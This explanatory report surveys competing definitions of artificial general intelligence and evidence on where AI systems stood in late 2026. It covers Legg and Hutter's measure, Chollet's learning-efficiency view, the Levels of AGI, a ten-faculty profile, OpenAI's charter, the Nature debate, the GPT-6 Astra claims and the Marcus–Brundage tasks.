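*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but expresses scepticism about many of the conclusions. One difficulty is deciding which abilities to credit to the pool of services itself. A large company can also develop almost any capability, because it employs people who can. If engineers have to build each new connector or harness, some of the generality comes from them. Duke University's ARC-AGI-3 harness, which nearly solved one game but made no difference on another, shows how much a designer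 can contribute. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for systems that extend themselves without this help.

Drexler also expected different services to run on largely separate systems. But the same language model now translates, writes code and proves theorems, so one component accounts for much of the range of tasks these services cover.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two AI systems start work at an insurance company, and each handles 50% of claims correctly at first and 80% after a month. System A keeps notes on the corrections it receives, while System B's developer uses the corrections B receives to update its weights every night. The company then deletes A's notes, and A's score falls back to 50%.

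A and B had both learned. A fell to 50% because it had stored what it learned outside its weights, and B would fall to 50% too if the developer restored its original weights. Clark and Chalmers make the same comparison when they say that removing an external part lowers a system's competence just as removing part of its brain would.

A better test uses a kind of claim that neither system has seen. If B gets 70% of these right and A gets 50%, B has learned something general that A's notes didn't capture. If both get 70%, the notes captured the general lesson too, and the remaining differences are practical. People can read A's notes, correct them and copy them to another system, but A has to find and reread them, which takes up room in its context window. B avoids this, but its updates are harder to inspect and may damage other skills.

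Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, the two systems would score differently even if they did equally well on the new claims, because A could get no credit for memory storage if its notes counted as a tool. That makes sense for measuring the model by itself, but performance on the new claims is more informative about how general the whole system is than where its memory is stored.

### Removing tools one at a time

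Removing a tool shows how much a system currently depends on it, but removing tools one at a time can understate that dependence when one tool can substitute for another. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks with all its tools, 70% without web search, 65% without notes and 30% without either. The two separate losses add up to 25 percentage points, but removing both tools lowers the completion rate by 50 points, because the agent can often search for what it didn't write down, or use its notes when it can't search. Testing every combination of five tools would require 32 versions of the system.

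A large drop in performance without the tool also doesn't prove that the model lacks the underlying ability. A model that practised with a tool during training may do badly without it because the situation is unfamiliar. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train a similar model without the tool. Even then, Clark and Chalmers could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues on the size of the drop but disagree about whether the ability counts.

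The existing evidence is narrow. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* removed parts of a small agent one by one, but only on HotpotQA questions, and the comparisons on Humanity's Last Exam removed all the tools at once. Neither tested whether a system remembers what it learned a month earlier.

### Learning in the weights during use

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the weights, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the original ones. Such a module is also an added part, so their objection is to systems that fetch or reread text instead of absorbing what they experience, not to added parts in general.

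Developers can already train experience into a model's weights between versions. Drexler notes that people learn as they work, whereas an AI system can do the two separately. A developer can collect experience from many copies, train on it centrally and distribute the result. But a copy that has to wait for the next version would fail a test of what it remembers from 48 hours earlier, and a customer's private corrections may not belong in a model that everyone uses.

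Changing a model's weights during use has had some success, mostly with small models. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues briefly trained a model with 8 billion weights on variations of each puzzle's examples before it answered. The model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test, several times as many as without this training. But each set of weight changes was used for only one puzzle, so the model didn't build up knowledge from one puzzle to the next.

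In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried to make a model's learning more lasting by having it write its own study material about a passage and train on it. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, up from about 33% before the training. But when it studied a series of passages, each update tended to damage what it had learned from earlier ones. A note store doesn't have this problem, because adding a note leaves the old ones intact.

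## The milestones for general intelligence and where systems stand

Whether an AI system counts as generally intelligent depends partly on the definition used. Five definitions matter most in the current debate. They measure different things, and two set no threshold.

### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a maze or a job, as long as it responds to the agent's actions and rewards it for doing well. Their measure is

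Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ that a computer could simulate

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a three-bit description counts for 1/8 and one with a ten-bit description for 1/1,024.

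There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations of what they observe. A complex environment is not always difficult. One with a large K is trivial if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Under this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A basic program that records which actions brought rewards and repeats them scores higher.

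Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, and that it depends almost entirely on environments with descriptions of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex. The measure also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score much higher than some learning programs.

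### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI games, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and allows for how much the new tasks differ from familiar ones. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for an hour, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent.

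A fair comparison therefore needs test-takers with similar prior knowledge. Chollet would limit tests to the knowledge people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, some things act on goals, and small numbers can be added. This is why the ARC-AGI-3 games contain no words or familiar symbols.

Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree and rejects the idea of an absolute "universal" intelligence. The natural milestone under his definition is learning as efficiently as people do across the range of things people can learn. The definition does not specify where a system stores what it learns. Chollet's formal model includes a state that the system updates after feedback, and an agent's notes could be part of that state even if its weights never change.

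### Levels of breadth and performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, is one of them. A general system's level depends on its performance on most non-physical tasks:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
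- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing has to match that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues classed the best chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging, and considered Competent the closest match for most earlier ideas of AGI. A system must also be able to learn new skills and recognise when to ask for help. It does not need a body, and it can qualify before anyone deploys it.

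The phrase "most tasks" is hard to apply because there is no agreed list of tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into several degrees, while Morris and colleagues use only "narrow" and "general". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging AGI claims, says that Google DeepMind still helps choose the benchmarks and revise the levels. Google DeepMind also builds some of the systems that the levels would rank.

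### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two conditions: the system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing each action.

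This threshold is ambiguous because "most" could refer to the number of projects or to their total value. In a market with eight projects that pay $100 and two that pay $1,000, an agent that does only the eight small projects better than people outperforms them on 80% of the projects but only 29% of the work by value.

Morris and colleagues place the threshold in OpenAI's charter at about their Exceptional level. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no definite economic value, and that laws or customs can prevent a capable system from producing any value. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, but they think it probably doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

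### A profile of ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), by another Google DeepMind team that included Legg, proposes a more detailed comparison with people. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

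Testers would give the system a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result would be a profile of the system's percentile rank on each of the ten faculties. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

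Most people would not be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be (0.5¹⁰). The real share is higher because people who are good at one tend to be good at others.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* turns off external tools for some tests. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. At a minimum, they want the people it is compared with to have the same tools.

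Researchers cannot yet use the profile to settle any dispute, because many of the tests don't exist. Large gaps remain in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues published describe imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) report in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google announced a contest to build the missing tests.

### Eight milestones

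None of the five definitions comes with a full set of tests, so the thresholds below combine the definitions with the closest available tests. "Levels" means the levels defined by Morris and colleagues, and "profile" means the proposal by Burnell and colleagues.

| Milestone | Which definitions require it | Test and threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in unfamiliar settings | Legg and Hutter, Chollet, Levels, profile | Master new environments with no more practice than the median person | Reached in ARC-AGI-3's games with OpenAI's memory features; not shown in open-ended settings |
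| Keeping what was learned for later tasks | Profile; Levels and Chollet less directly | Days later, solve new problems of a kind taught once, as well as the median adult | Partly possible with saved notes; no comparison with people |
| Reliability over long tasks | OpenAI; Levels and profile less directly | Finish tasks of a week or more as often as a professional | Not shown; success still falls sharply on longer tasks |
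| Judgement where success cannot be checked | OpenAI and profile, by implication | Experts who don't know who did the work accept it as often as a professional's | Not reached |
| Breadth of paid work | OpenAI | Beat professionals on more than half of a representative sample of work | Not reached; 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Knowing what one does not know | Levels, profile | Confidence matches accuracy at least as well as it does for the median adult | Varies widely between models; no comparison with people |
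| Producing new knowledge | None of the five explicitly | Experts accept an unaided result as new and important | Reached in mathematics; not in a test of other sciences |
| Acting in the physical world | None as a strict condition; the profile includes motor control | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Specialised systems drive cars; not shown for a general system |

### Learning and remembering

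GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for any of these milestones. ARC Prize counts the player's moves because they show how much experience of a game the player needed, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure. But Chollet's definition includes all of a system's experience, and the count leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice that went into Astra's training.

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people and still learn better than they do. Current models are far from meeting that standard, even if they need few moves in a game. ARC Prize also warns that its games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and that solving all of them would not prove a system is AGI.

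For retention, Burnell and colleagues distinguish failing to learn a new fact from learning it and later losing it, two failures that look alike from outside. They also count forgetting as an ability, because a good memory discards information that is out of date. Agents with note stores can already carry facts from one task to the next, but an old note can mislead them, so discarding outdated information may be harder than retaining facts. The research firm Forrester classes Astra as an early form of competent AGI, yet according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, its analysts acknowledge that the learning they saw lasted only for a single session.

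### Long tasks and judgement

None of the definitions specifies how reliable a system must be. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus comes closest in a definition quoted by Morris and colleagues, which says that an AGI should be about as reliable as a person or better. METR's first study found that people often fail at long tasks too, so requiring near-perfect success would mean requiring more than human ability.

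Agents still seem unreliable on long tasks. The tasks they complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those they complete half the time, and in October OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

Judgement is harder to measure because somebody has to assess each result. Models fell short in both METR's test-design task and Epoch AI's trial. Outside testing, Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too freely, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops lose money, so one case proves little, but these mistakes would not have produced an error message.

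### Paid work

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Even a score of 50% would not meet the definition of general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The index covers only remote freelance projects, and work passes if it is as good as a professional's.

Progress on the charter's other condition, autonomy, is easier to see. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

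### Knowing what one does not know

A person or system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Artificial Analysis' guessing rates, which range from 4% to 59% for recent leading models, are a simpler measure. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% without showing any knowledge of its own limits.

A 2025 study by Loru and colleagues offers a rare direct comparison of people and models. According to *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus and two co-authors, both rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material was explicitly uncertain. The models tested are now old, and nobody seems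 to have repeated the comparison with the systems of late 2026.

### New knowledge and physical work

Most people never make a scientific discovery, so a definition of AGI based on the median adult cannot require one. OpenAI nevertheless pictures AGI as able to produce new science, and AI systems already produce new results in mathematics. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) uses this case to point out that an achievement spread over several systems is not evidence that any one of them is general. AI systems have a weaker record in other sciences, as the Carnegie Mellon University test found.

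AI systems can therefore pass a milestone that almost no person reaches and fail others that most people pass. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that current models are superhuman at many tasks but struggle with some very basic ones, according to R&D World.

Definitions of general intelligence differ most clearly on whether a system must be able to do physical work. Morris and colleagues say that a body would make a system more general but is not a condition for AGI. An earlier list of tests by Marcus includes working as a cook in any kitchen, a harder version of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Waymo's self-driving cars already do one physical job, and the company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers, but a car that drives well is still a narrow system. The AGI Society found evaluations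 of Astra in areas such as browsing, software and professional work, but not in robotics.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already are AGI. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They reason that no individual can do everything, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field. People also judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without examining each other's brains, and they think machines should be judged the same way.

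They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises. The first is adequate conversation, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. In their view, leading models have reached the first two tiers, and the third is a requirement only for superintelligence.

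Much of the article answers objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of the replies, along with criticism from philosophers:

- Models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues answer that an oracle that replied correctly but only when asked would still be intelligent. Will Conner replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example doesn't address this.
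- Models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story objects that they defined AGI by what people can do, so they cannot dismiss some human abilities as irrelevant.
- Similar behaviour can have different causes. Tim Maudlin notes that a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible input could imitate a person perfectly without being intelligent.

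Maudlin's table shows that behaviour cannot guarantee intelligence. The table is weaker evidence about real models, because somebody must enter all its answers beforehand, whereas models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Story's objection is more damaging to the argument as Chen and colleagues state it, although a definition limited to non-physical tasks would avoid it.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term AGI, which originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations. They also argue that high test scores are poor evidence of such competence, since developers can train systems on similar material. To show how behaviour can mislead, they cite a 1964 experiment in which researchers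 trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people. The birds succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

Burnell and colleagues recount that the 2007 book that helped establish the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) described AGI as able to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that breadth and level of ability are separate, and that the first large language models were already general, though not very good.

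Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is less convincing. They cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast, and companies can be slow to adopt systems that are already capable. Their argument about testing is stronger, because agents in Epoch AI's trial and the Remote Labor Index also did much worse at real work than their scores on short-answer tests suggest.

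### The claims of September 2026

The dispute intensified when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman closed a press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept connected with the company's mission, Huxiu reports. At the same event he predicted that people would look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In a later interview he said he personally thought "we're there", though OpenAI's launch materials do not claim that AGI has been reached.

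Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang promised OpenAI more of Nvidia's chips in the same message, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution that day. Huang had also said that AGI existed in a March interview with Lex Fridman, who defined it as an AI that could start a technology business and build it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) describes this definition as very unusual. Huang thought an AI might manage this with a briefly popular app, but said there was no chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. In August, according to TechSpot, Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

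Critics used stricter standards. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that the claims fail by OpenAI's own definition.

### Astra against the proposed tests

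The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests proposed since 1950. It started from the fact that neither Brockman's nor Huang's September statement gave a definition, test or threshold. The comparison includes Turing's test, Wozniak's coffee test, Nils Nilsson's employment test (whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for), ARC-AGI, METR's time horizons and the Levels of AGI.

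For some of these tests, including Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Diario TI reports that the review separates such results from direct tests of Astra, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. The review concludes that the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra AGI. This does not show that Astra lacks general intelligence, because some abilities, such as those needed for the coffee test, have not been tested.

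### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The comparison also includes ten tasks that Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet in 2024, which runs until the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Five tasks require a system to:

- follow a film it hasn't seen before
- answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel
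- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within hours
- write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases

Two more are to write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language and to convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. The last three are to produce books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.

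*On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces a comment Marcus wrote when Astra came out, in which he said that no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. At least two now look within reach. Astra worked out nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, although these are much simpler than commercial ones, and it helped turn the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that software could check. The bet requires success with almost any game and with arbitrary proofs, so these results aren't enough to complete either task.

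Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because ordinary people or working professionals can do only seven of the ten tasks, so a system needs at least one prize-worthy achievement to reach eight. A system could be Competent on Morris and colleagues' scale, or above the median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, and still not complete eight tasks.

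### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

One way to separate the two is to imagine that everyone accepted the same test results. Any disagreement that remained would be about definitions.

The dispute over learning efficiency is mainly about definitions. Both sides agree that language models need far more words to learn from than a child does. Chollet thinks this bears directly on how intelligent the models are. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The disputes over having a body, setting one's own goals and the mechanism behind the behaviour are also mainly about definitions. So is the choice between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, because nobody disputes either number.

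Other disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. If Walsh is right, somebody should be able to list simple tasks that children can do and Astra cannot. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that high scores come from practice on similar material, scores should fall when testers change the tasks slightly. Experiments could also show whether an agent can use next month what it learned today, but nobody has published a test that compares leading systems with people on this.

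Disagreements about errors are partly about facts and partly about the definition of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories and state them confidently, so mistakes cannot disqualify a machine. Testers can measure how often models make such mistakes and whether they give any warning. How many mistakes a general intelligence may make depends on the definition. Only a comparison with people under the same conditions, such as the one Burnell and colleagues propose, would show whether people would meet the same limit.
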